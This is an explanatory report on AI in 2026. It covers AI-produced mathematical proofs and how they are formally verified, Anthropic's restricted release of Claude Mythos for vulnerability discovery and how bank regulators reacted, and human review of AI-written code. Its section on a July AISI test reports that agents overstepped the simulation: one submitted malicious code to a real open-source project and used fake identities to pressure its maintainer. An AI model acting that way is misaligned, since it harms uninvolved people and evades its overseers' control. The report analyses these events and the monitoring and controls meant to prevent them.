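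The group also wants companies to publish their prompts and to say how many problems of similar difficulty the model failed to solve. The case for this is less obvious in mathematics than in other sciences, because anyone can check a finished proof without knowing where it came from. In *A Modest Proposal*, Woit (2026) argues that mathematicians should still demand as much detail about methods as experimental scientists give. Others could then use the same methods, and disputes over priority would be easier to settle. Journals could also distinguish results that took human insight from those obtained by typing "solve problem X". One of Woit's readers objected that nobody asks human mathematicians to document their inspiration. That is true, but a company's success rate, unlike a person's inspiration, helps students and funders judge which problems are still worth years of human work.

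### The October release

OpenAI released its results on 6 October, a week after the recommendations. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the 722 manuscripts described progress on 372 problems. Constantin adds that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in 11. Constantin also says that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the papers came with computer-checkable proof code.

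OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it drew on AGMAI's advice. The table compares AGMAI's main recommendations with what OpenAI did.

| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| No testing of advanced problems on unreleased models | Used an unreleased model and said such testing should continue |
| A repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository and said it was exploring community-hosted alternatives |
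| Prompts, a summary of the reasoning, time and cost for each result | Published ten summaries of reasoning and estimates of the computing used |
| Formal proofs as far as possible | Published Lean code for about 45% of the papers |
| The number of comparable problems the model failed to solve, and how the company chose them | Reported about 4,000 attempted problems |
| Money for human understanding, with non-profit bodies choosing the projects | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes, with details to follow |

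OpenAI followed part of the technical advice but rejected the request AGMAI had put first. Its reason is that testing unreleased models helps it develop better tools for scientists. The figure of 4,000 attempts is useful, but readers can't tell from it how many of the unsolved problems were as hard as the solved ones. Solving only the easiest problems on a long list would be much less impressive than solving a tenth of the problems at every level of difficulty.

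On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 others, for example to repair proofs or clarify assumptions, according to Jinrongjie's *OpenAI Withdraws Three Mathematics Papers over a Sign Error* (2026). Many more errors may remain among the 722 papers, because nobody could have read more than a fraction of them in a day. OpenAI warned that some of the roughly 400 papers without a computer-checkable proof could have problems.

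### How mathematicians reacted

The Association for Human Mathematics (2026), whose members boycott AI companies, condemned the release the next day. It said mathematicians had not asked for this work and called publishing more than 700 files at once "a demonstration of power". It urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, and Terence Tao reposted the statement. The association's best point is that OpenAI cited AGMAI's advice while ignoring its central request, which is close to the misuse Hairer had feared. But the charge of "total disregard" for scientific norms is overstated, since OpenAI disclosed the number of attempts, explained its withdrawals and published many formal proofs. AGMAI's members were calmer and called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

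Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected responses from mathematicians, some of whom had worked on the problems for years. Xiaolei Wu found almost all of group theory's major open problems in the section on that field. Roman Sauer recognised a favourite technique in the solutions to two problems that he thought could not have been further apart. The technique came from his paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended it. He concluded that mathematicians should take a much broader view of what a mathematician does, rather than retreat to whatever they currently regard as human qualities.

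Henry Wilton, who cared about more than a dozen of the problems, expected it to take months to check and digest the proofs, and thought the quality of the writing varied wildly. He described open problems as a resource, built up over decades or centuries, that gave the field long-term goals and a measure of progress. OpenAI had used up a large part of it in a day. Nicholas Williams pointed out that mathematicians also have to work out what the good conjectures are, so the supply is not fixed. But a new conjecture may take years to become a shared goal, and an AI could settle it long before then.

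### How a computer checks a proof

Nobody needs to know who or what wrote a proof in order to check it by computer. With Lean, formal verification works as follows:

1. Someone writes the theorem in Lean's language, with an exact definition of every object it mentions. Many of these definitions are already in Mathlib, a shared library that mathematicians maintain.
2. A person or an AI writes the proof as a program. Each step must follow from definitions, earlier theorems or a handful of basic axioms.
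3. Lean expands the program into elementary logical steps, and a small core program called the kernel checks them one at a time. If any step fails, the kernel rejects the proof.
4. The checker asks Lean to list every axiom that the proof used.
5. A person compares the formal statement with the theorem that mathematicians wanted to prove.

Suppose a proof contains the line *a* − (*b* − *c*) = *a* − *b* − *c*. The right-hand side should end in + *c*. A tired referee might miss the mistake on page 90, but the kernel would reject the line because it does not follow from the rules of arithmetic. A complete formal proof should likewise have exposed the sign error behind OpenAI's three withdrawals.

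noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a technology company's account of an earlier OpenAI release, describes this as moving trust from the model to Lean's kernel. The kernel is small enough for experts to inspect. They can also write a second kernel independently and run the same proof through it, which protects against a bug that an AI might exploit while searching for anything the first kernel will accept.

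A doctor who reviews an AI's diagnosis can misjudge it, but a proof assistant's kernel, if sound, accepts every valid step and no invalid ones. It therefore does not matter whether the AI worked alone, and nobody has to watch it work.

Humans still need to judge whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem. One of Woit's readers worried that the million lines of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof might contain an axiom that assumed the result. The list of axioms would reveal that. But if a definition differed slightly from the usual one, the list would not reveal it, and Lean would have correctly checked a proof of the wrong theorem.

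### Certifying the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was found with the company's AI model Claude and was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take a person more than six months to read at one line per second without sleeping. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

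Nobody had to do that, because the statement itself is short. The hypothesis is about where a function of complex numbers, the zeta function, equals zero. (A complex number has a real part and an imaginary part.) Mathlib contained a formal version of the hypothesis long before there was a proof. In words, it is:

If the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2.

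Someone checking this statement has to know why it excludes some numbers. It excludes the negative even whole numbers because the zeta function is zero at all of them, which would make the statement false. At 1 the function is undefined in ordinary mathematics, but Lean requires a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one by convention. Excluding 1 ensures that this convention cannot affect the theorem.

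A statement that is too weak would be more dangerous than a false one, because it could have a valid proof. Suppose somebody had accidentally restricted the statement to numbers whose real part is greater than 1. Mathematicians have long known that the zeta function has no zeros there, so the restricted statement would be easy to prove, and Lean would accept the proof even though it added nothing new. Checkers can guard against such mistakes by using the "challenge file" that AGMAI asks companies to supply, which contains the statement without the proof. A program called comparator confirms that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement, so people need to read only the challenge file and the definitions it uses.

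Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, ran further computer checks, and his *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed the result and its extension to a family of related functions. He also confirmed a 76,000-line version that appeared on 25 November. It is more than 200 times shorter, which gives people a better chance of understanding the argument.

A checker does not need access to Claude or its prompts for any of this. The certificate would be just as good even if Anthropic had been careless or dishonest about how it found the proof. On credit, Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Alpöge said he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". An outsider would need a record of their exchanges to judge how much each contributed, which is one use for the disclosure that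 AGMAI and Woit want.

### The committee on Yang–Mills theory

The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in one sentence, but other theorems are much harder to compare with their formal versions. On 26 October, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. The proof solves half of another Millennium problem. The other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November.

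Physicists had used this theory for decades without a rigorous definition, so someone had to judge whether the mathematical object in OpenAI's proof was the theory physicists mean. A kernel cannot judge that, and specialists are best able to, so a certificate from Lean experts alone would have been less convincing here than it was for the Riemann hypothesis.

In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues also criticised OpenAI for not properly crediting the earlier human work on which the proof rests. Formal verification could not have revealed this fault, because a proof can be valid without citing anything. Four weeks before the proof's release, AGMAI had asked companies to search the literature thoroughly, and on 6 October, 20 days before the release, OpenAI had promised better citations. This suggests that AGMAI's advice on credit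 had achieved little by then, although it is only one case and OpenAI had had little time to change its habits.

### Changing what universities reward

Mathematicians have more control over their appointments and journals than over AI companies. In late October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met for two days at Harvard to discuss how research should change. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that the profession stop placing the highest value on being first to prove a result, especially when an AI tool can produce the argument with little work.

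Departments would also give credit for posing good questions, maintaining formal libraries and turning verified AI proofs into mathematics that people can read. Someone who proved a theorem independently would still get credit if an AI had proved it too. Job applicants could submit explanatory videos. During the transition, departments might let them leave out research plans, so that young mathematicians would not have to predict which problems AI will not have solved by the time they are hired.

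The report also suggests that large teams list who did what, as laboratory scientists do. Where roles are unclear, the authors should collectively understand the paper in detail and take responsibility for it. Neither formal nor AI-based checking replaces this duty. By that standard, many of OpenAI's October papers probably had no one who could qualify as an author when they appeared. The report recommends using formal proof to supplement existing practice, with subject experts guiding the libraries. Their work on definitions matters because an error in a shared definition could affect every theorem that uses it.

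In *Mathematics of the Future*, an essay published the day before OpenAI's October release, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) want mathematicians to give up an "ownership culture" based on priority and publication records. They want people to use AI to explore new areas, interpret its results, and repair and formalise the existing literature. They also expect society to keep paying for mathematicians, partly because students want human teachers and partly because donors have endowed posts that universities generally cannot repurpose. These arguments are more reassuring for people who already have such posts than for doctoral students, since an endowment can preserve the number of jobs without creating new ones.

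For hiring and graduate training, Etingof and Gerovitch would no longer treat papers alone as decisive, and would rely more on talks, discussion, oral examinations, mentoring and joint work. This approach may stay useful longer than some of the Harvard proposals, because an applicant can ask an AI to write an expository article or a video script but cannot so easily get its help with an unexpected question at a blackboard. Both documents also want the profession to accommodate mathematicians who avoid AI, and this approach suits them because they would not have to compete on the number of papers.

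However, oral assessment takes much more of a committee's time than counting papers, and it may favour confident speakers and people who can afford to travel. The Harvard report warns that its own changes could temporarily increase the burden on staff. A department with several hundred applicants could question only those on a shortlist, and it would still have to choose them using written work that an AI might have produced.

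## Cybersecurity: restricted access to Claude Mythos and the response of banks and their regulators

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was better than nearly all specialists at finding flaws in software, and that it would not release the model to the public. Such flaws are urgent for a bank because someone else may find and use them before the bank repairs them.

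### Why Anthropic withheld the model

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker misuse a program, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of it. Anthropic wrote in its 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that AI models can now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributes this ability to its skill at programming and reasoning.

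Within weeks the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in the video program FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. As with open problems in mathematics, no comparison group is needed, because experts had years to find the flaws and did not. But these results are weaker evidence than a proof of a famous conjecture, because nobody knows how carefully anyone had examined those particular lines.

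People must find a flaw before they can repair or exploit it, so a general release of Claude Mythos would have helped attackers as well as defenders. Anthropic said that before such a release it needed safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. Until then, it would give selected organisations access through its Project Glasswing programme.

The 11 launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and one bank, JPMorgan Chase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model for defensive work, such as searching their own and open-source programs for flaws, and Anthropic expected them to share what they learned where they could. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of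 text) they put into the model and $125 per million it produced. *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) called the arrangement a departure from how companies had released their leading models.

Access has since widened. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, in over 15 countries. On 6 October Anthropic introduced three levels of access that security teams can apply for, and said it would move the existing members into one of them.

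### More flaws than people can repair

The first update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), on 22 May, reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious, and its staff thought Claude Mythos raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

Anthropic had also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anyone can read the code of such projects, and volunteers often maintain them. The table tracks the flaws the model rated as serious.

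| Stage by 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Those that people had assessed | 1,752 |
| Those that proved real | 1,587 |
| Those that proved both real and serious | 1,094 |
| Serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers had repaired | 75 |

(The 530 include some flaws that Anthropic reported without a human assessment, because the maintainers had asked for them directly.)

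Six security firms did most of the assessments. They and Anthropic rejected about 9% of the findings as false and judged another 28% to be real but less serious than the model had estimated. Human review is therefore useful here, even though the model finds flaws that people miss. It is also easier than reviewing a diagnosis, because a security researcher can try to reproduce the flaw and see whether the program fails. This reduces the risk of overriding a correct answer, although judging how much harm a flaw could do is less clear-cut.

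After a flaw is confirmed, somebody has to check whether a fix already exists and write a detailed report, the maintainer has to design a patch (a corrected version of the code), and users have to install it. The serious flaws took an average of two weeks each to patch. Maintainers were already receiving large numbers of poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

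By convention, researchers publish a vulnerability 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch appears if that comes sooner. A small project with ten serious flaws that repaired them one at a time, at two weeks each, would have fixed only six when the 90 days ran out. A spokesperson for the European Union's cybersecurity agency told S&P Global (2026) that the existing system of disclosure and patching could become "structurally inadequate".

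Anthropic gives two less worrying reasons for the low number of repairs. Most of the 90-day periods had only recently begun, and maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it. But it also acknowledges that its reports were adding to the work of people who already had too much. Organisations with paid staff managed better. Mozilla repaired 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser. Business customers using a weaker public model repaired more than 2,100 in three weeks, largely because they were working on their own code.

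The shortage is therefore worst among volunteers, and Anthropic's original budget did little for them. The company offered up to $100 million in free use of the model but only $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because free use costs Anthropic less than its list price and partners can use the model to write patches as well as find flaws. In June Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding vulnerabilities to repairing them. AI-written patches should help, but somebody still has to decide whether to trust them.

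### What supervisors want from bank boards

Banks are an obvious target, and many run on a mix of computer systems, some of them decades old. The US Treasury and the Federal Reserve met bank chiefs to discuss Mythos. According to S&P Global, by 11 May regulators in the United States, Britain and the European Union had talked to bank executives about the model's capabilities and how to strengthen the banks' defences. Robin Vince, the head of BNY, described Mythos as an "entirely predictable evolution of the technology".

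In mid-May the UK Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority issued a joint statement, published by the FCA. They said that current models could already do more than a skilled practitioner, and do it faster, on a larger scale and at lower cost. The statement brought together existing expectations and added no new ones.

The European Central Bank (ECB) went further. On 7 July Claudia Buch, who chairs its supervisory board, wrote to the chief executives of the large banks it supervises directly and gave them until 31 October to submit an action plan. A&O Shearman's *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, a law firm's briefing, lists six areas the plans must cover:

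- finding and protecting every system that an attacker could reach
- repairing vulnerabilities faster and in larger numbers
- improving monitoring, with AI tools where appropriate
- strengthening governance, training and checks on suppliers
- replacing outdated technology and limiting how far an intruder can move
- preparing for crises, recovering from attacks and sharing information

The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA followed on 19 November with a set of "effective practices". The table compares what the authorities want from boards and senior managers.

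| Authority and date | Status | What boards should do |
|---|---|---|
| US Treasury and Federal Reserve, spring | Talks with bank chiefs | No formal expectations by 29 May |
| UK Treasury, Bank of England and FCA, May | Reminder of existing expectations | Understand the risks well enough to set strategy and oversee controls; invest accordingly, especially where systems are outdated |
| ECB, July | Action plan due by 31 October | Reconsider IT strategy and tolerance for risk; assess whether budgets, staff and tools are sufficient |
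| UK regulators, November | Non-binding practices | Treat cyber risk as a core business risk; seek assurance that controls will work during an attack |

The American entry is based on *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026), which contrasts the ECB's activity with the lack of formal expectations in the United States.

The ECB's request is the easiest to enforce, because a supervisor can see whether a bank has submitted a plan and judge its quality. In its *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), dated 9 November, the ECB said it was assessing the plans and would share good practices with the industry. Ten days later it published its *Supervisory priorities 2027-29* (2026), which focus on banks' financial resilience and their operational resilience, meaning their ability to keep services running through a disruption. The priorities guide how the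 ECB uses its supervisors' time, so boards can expect the subject to stay on the agenda after they submit their plans.

Walker (2026), in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*, reports that the ECB's latest annual review found deficiencies in IT and security at 92% of lenders. These are general weaknesses that AI did not cause, and they do not necessarily lead to successful attacks. A European report a few months earlier had found relatively few major incidents related to cybersecurity. But existing weaknesses become more dangerous when attackers can find them quickly and cheaply.

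In a Bank of England and FCA survey of British firms, 88% of respondents expected the cyber capabilities of leading AI models to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years, according to Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026). Incidents reported to the FCA in October 2026 reached their second-highest monthly total in five years, 52% above the previous 18-month peak in May 2025. The figures do not show how many of those incidents involved AI.

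Supervisors want banks to move faster while keeping people in control, which may be difficult. The UK regulators warned in November that attackers may now exploit a vulnerability within hours or days instead of weeks or months. They want firms to look for weaknesses continuously, and they encourage automatic patching where feasible. They also want human oversight that is "meaningful, risk-based and capable of changing outcomes", and note that an AI system may give different results when it assesses the same thing twice.

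Requiring a person to approve every patch could use up the few hours available, but if the person only watches, a faulty patch could stop payments before anyone steps in. A bank could reasonably install routine patches automatically on systems it can easily restore, and require approval for changes to its payment system. Directors cannot judge individual patches, but they can ask how many serious flaws remain unfixed and for how long, and whether the bank has rehearsed its response to a fast attack. The ECB wants banks to run such exercises.

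Boards also have limited control over their suppliers. The ECB holds banks fully accountable for the risks of IT services they buy, but a bank cannot rewrite a technology company's software. It can seek repair deadlines in its contracts, though a small bank may lack the bargaining power to get them. *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reports that by December critics wanted the authorities to find "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by big technology companies.

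Even a bank with the best model may struggle to use it well. If it can repair only a few hundred flaws a month, ten thousand correct reports are of little use. After talking to firms, the FCA published observations in September on what it called harness engineering, the controls and processes around a model that make its outputs useful, safe and reliable (summarised in Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). In November the UK regulators added that access to advanced AI does not automatically improve a firm's defences.

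### The July test at the AI Security Institute

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what new models can do before their public release. In late July 2026, it gave seven models a simulated network to attack. AISI's *Incident Report* describes what happened when some of the AI agents, systems that work through many steps by themselves, went outside the simulation.

For the test, AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse to measure the models' full ability. The public cannot get the models without these safeguards.

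In ten of the 122 runs, an agent took actions against real people or organisations that were not part of the test. AISI counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, a 24-year-old student in Texas had warned the maintainer about the code.

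AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it concluded that several attempts had only narrowly failed, and that vigilant people, rather than a technical barrier, had stopped them.

By these figures, Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, about one in five. That is not a reliable estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere, because most of the actions belonged to a single line of activity, and later agents used accounts and material that an earlier one had left behind. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules. The mistake can't fully explain the overstepping, since agents also overstepped in runs where they had what they needed.

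The agents had also not been told not to deceive real people. AISI says it was not clear with earlier models that such an instruction was necessary. Nobody was monitoring for this behaviour as it happened. It began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it only three days later, on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. Staff then stopped all the runs within an hour.

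AISI has since tightened its rules on internet access and is introducing monitoring that can block actions during a test. It has also searched about 40,000 records of earlier tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

In its first analysis, AISI found mixed evidence on whether the model mistook the maintainer for part of the simulation, and could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. It still concluded that the behaviour deserved attention simply because it was sustained and new.

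Anthropic said it planned its own assessment of the records from the July test. It had already examined four incidents in another partner's tests. Confusion is a plausible explanation for those incidents because, according to Anthropic, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it.

### Misuse and acting beyond the task

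Project Glasswing and the July test involve two different threats. The first is that a criminal or hostile state uses a capable model to break into computers, and the model does what its user wants. The second is that a model does something its user never wanted while carrying out a legitimate task.

Choosing users carefully protects against misuse but not against a model that goes beyond its task. AISI was about as trustworthy a user as Anthropic could find, and its staff had no wish to attack anyone. Trusted users may face more of this danger because they often get models with fewer restrictions. iTnews reports that Mythos 5 lacks the safety filters in Fable 5, the version anyone can use. Nobody has shown that those filters would have stopped the agent in July, but they would have been another obstacle.

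To limit what a model can do beyond its task, an organisation has to restrict the model's access to other systems, monitor it while it works and be able to stop it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that testing before release is necessary but cannot be the main form of control. It recommends staged deployment, live monitoring and permission that has to be renewed. One reason is that, according to Anthropic, Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour appeared only after staff had begun using it inside the company. Utah's plan for automatic prescriptions is similar, but it reduces doctors' review as evidence accumulates, while the live monitoring recommended here would continue throughout.

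Banks face both threats at once. Most of the supervisors' advice is about outsiders who use AI to attack a bank, but they also encourage banks to defend themselves with AI, and a defensive system may need wide access to the bank's network. The ECB expects a risk assessment and human oversight before a bank uses such tools. After July, a sensible risk assessment would consider what the tool might do to computers outside the bank as well as the bank's own.

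### Who decides which organisations get protection

When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, the software developer Simon Willison welcomed the investment but called the restriction on access "bad news for those of us who are not trusted partners". The early partners were mostly very large American companies. S&P Global reports that Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and BNY got access after JPMorgan, while banks in the eurozone still had none on 8 May. The Dutch bank ING was relying on suppliers that had access.

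Mathematicians made a similar complaint when they warned that testing problems on unreleased models would create a two-tier system. Mathematicians without access may lose credit for a theorem, whereas in cybersecurity, organisations without it may be more vulnerable to theft.

Anthropic replies that repairs to shared software protect everyone who uses it. People who have never heard of Project Glasswing benefit when Mozilla fixes Firefox or volunteers repair a program that runs on most of the world's servers. For the same reason, the company chose organisations whose software many others depend on. For most of those that joined in June, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

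This reply is convincing for shared software but not for programs that only one organisation uses. A scan of JPMorgan's internal systems does not help a savings bank in Portugal that runs its own 30-year-old code. The delay also matters because in June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. An organisation that gets access near the end of that period has little time to fix the flaws it finds, and those with the fewest security staff would probably need the most time.

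A general release would not have been fairer in practice, because attackers would have received the model on the same day as defenders. Attackers need only one flaw that works, while defenders have to find and repair as many as possible. Somebody has to choose who gets access until effective safeguards exist, and the stronger criticism is that a private company makes the choice. Anthropic sells the model to the organisations it selects, and three of the launch partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also offer Anthropic's models through their own cloud services. The choices may still have been good ones, since those companies run software on which much of the world depends, but an organisation that Anthropic turns down has no independent body to appeal to.

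Anthropic suggested in April that an independent organisation, with members from business and government, might be best suited to such work in the medium term. Six months later, Anthropic had made it easier to apply for access but was still running the programme itself. Letting a government decide on access would also cause problems, especially for foreign banks. According to a notice on Anthropic's website, the US government once used export controls to order the suspension of all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A European bank that depends on such a model for its defence therefore has to consider what it would do if the US government cut off access.

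## Software: supervising systems that write most of the code

In spring 2026, volunteers could not repair software flaws as fast as Claude Mythos found them. Companies that use AI to write software have a similar problem, because their engineers struggle to read code as fast as AI writes it. Customarily, a second engineer reads each proposed change before it joins the shared code, which keeps a human in the loop. This was practical because writing code usually took longer than reading it, as the programmer Armin Ronacher points out in *The Final Bottleneck*. He hears from more and more people who no longer know what is in their own codebase.

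### How much of Anthropic's code Claude writes

Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, and in the third quarter each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Jinrongjie's *Claude Wrote More Than 90% of Anthropic's Code Contributions in September 2026* (2026) attributes both figures to the company's filing with the US securities regulator. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude's share was over 80% in May and that code per engineer had risen eightfold by the second quarter. If both multiples refer to the same measure, code per engineer grew more than fivefold in one quarter.

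These figures come from Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares and so had an interest in impressive numbers, though investors could also sue it over false ones. The bigger problem is that lines of code are a poor measure of useful work. Anthropic wrote that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much, and the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Addy Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites data from the analytics firm GitClear in which developers produced roughly four times the code for about 12% more delivered value. The number of lines is still a reasonable measure for oversight, because a reviewer has to read useless code too.

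Anthropic also estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). Leading a task means doing most of it from a general instruction while people only supervise. ITHome's *Claude Already Leads 26% of Anthropic's Internal AI R&D Work* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, Claude investigated how staff carried them out, and a separate copy of Claude rated how much of each task was automated. It rated none as fully autonomous. Because Claude rated its own share of the work, an outsider could re-rate a few hundred tasks by hand to check whether the ratings were fair.

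### How much a person can read

Suppose an engineer can review 500 lines of code an hour for four hours a day, or 2,000 lines a day, and the team used to produce 1,000 lines a day. All the numbers are illustrative except the 45-fold rise applied in the last row, which Anthropic reported.

| Lines produced per day | Hours needed to read them all | Share the engineer can read |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 100% |
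| 2,000 | 4 | 100% |
| 10,000 | 20 | 20% |
| 45,000 | 90 | 4.4% |

Suppose an engineer has 1,000 lines of code to review each day and time to review 2,000. If output doubles, the engineer can still review everything by giving up spare time. If output instead rises tenfold, to 10,000 lines, 8,000 go unread each day unless the team finds four more reviewers.

The engineer therefore has to choose which lines to read. Suppose 1,500 of the 10,000 new lines handle payments, passwords or data deletion. The engineer can read all of those in three hours and spend the fourth reading a random sample of 500 lines from the other 8,500. Automated tests and a second AI can check all 10,000.

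| Check | Lines covered | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Full reading by the engineer | 1,500 | Errors that look right to a tired or unfamiliar reader |
| Random sample read by the engineer | 500 of the other 8,500 | Most errors that occur only once |
| Automated tests | All 10,000 | Any failure that nobody thought to test for |
| Review by another AI | All 10,000 | Errors that both AI systems are prone to |

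Any given line outside the critical code has about a 6% chance of being in the sample, so a single bad line will usually be missed. If the AI has made the same mistake in 20 scattered places, the chance of sampling at least one of them is about 70%. Sampling is therefore much better at finding mistakes the AI repeats than rare ones. It also depends on the engineer putting the right 1,500 lines in the critical group, which is hard when nobody has read the code.

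Some engineers already work at this pace. Boris Cherny of Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that he had shipped 27 changes one day and 22 the next, all written by Claude (Fortune, 2026). Over an eight-hour day, 27 changes is about one every 18 minutes. Anthropic acknowledged in an undated product announcement, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, that review had become a bottleneck, and relayed its customers' complaint that many changes are skimmed rather than read closely.

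### Supervision in layers

*When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (Stolze and Strässle, August 2026) reports interviews with five software practitioners about how they keep AI-written code under control. The five were a chief technology officer, an engineering manager, a team lead and two senior engineers, working on products that ranged from construction software to an energy utility's website. One said that reviewing AI-written code by hand took three to four times as long as generating it.

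The engineers described three layers of control:

1. Before the AI writes anything, people set out what they want in detail, including conventions that colleagues used to pick up by working together. The technology officer estimated that two thirds of the time now goes into refining these specifications.
2. Once the code exists, automatic checks run on all of it. Besides testing whether the program works, they can detect duplicated code or a breach of the team's design rules, and they reject the change if it fails.
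3. People look at what the first two layers cannot settle, such as whether a design will still make sense in three years. Some watch the AI as it works and interrupt when it goes off course, which is closer to having a human on the loop.

An AI may ignore a written convention, the first layer, but an automatic check, the second, applies no matter how the code was written. One engineer's policy was to turn every rule that matters into an automatic check, which leaves people free to handle the rest.

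Supervising these systems doesn't require anyone to understand every line of code. One engineer thought people should instead be able to reconstruct what a system does when they need to, using logs and diagrams. Another would accept less understanding for a short-lived prototype but wanted someone to understand every statement in a change to a database. That seems sensible, but it causes problems when people misjudge what matters. At one company, AI-written changes piled up for months faster than people could review them, and the team eventually had to discard and rewrite a substantial feature. The manager thought that without AI they would have produced less code and might have noticed the problem earlier.

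With five participants, the study can describe practices but not how common they are. One of the five, a senior engineer at a digital agency, is Strässle, who became an author after his interview. Stolze had settled the themes before Strässle joined and checked his quotations independently, but Strässle still helped present his own views. The interviewees came from a survey of 50 alumni of one Swiss institution in late 2025, before much of the growth at Anthropic. Nobody measured whether teams with three layers ship fewer defects. Stolze and Strässle also cite an experiment with 151 professional developers that found no significant difference in how easily others could maintain code written with and without AI, so the decline in quality their participants feared is not inevitable.

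### Whether overseeing AI makes people worse at it

The layered approach reserves human attention for the hardest judgements. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that working with AI agents weakens the abilities people need to make those judgements. They reason that nobody can test in advance everything an agent might do, so somebody has to watch it work. In their account, the agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than its user can follow, and asks for permission so often that the user starts approving requests without thinking. The user also practises the underlying task less and loses the skill to spot mistakes. They add that if developers train the next version on users' approvals, it may learn to produce confident summaries that users readily approve.

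The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the third step in 1983, calling it an irony of automation that the better a machine works, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. For coding agents, Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to match what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also cite developers' reports of boredom and lost attention, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays.

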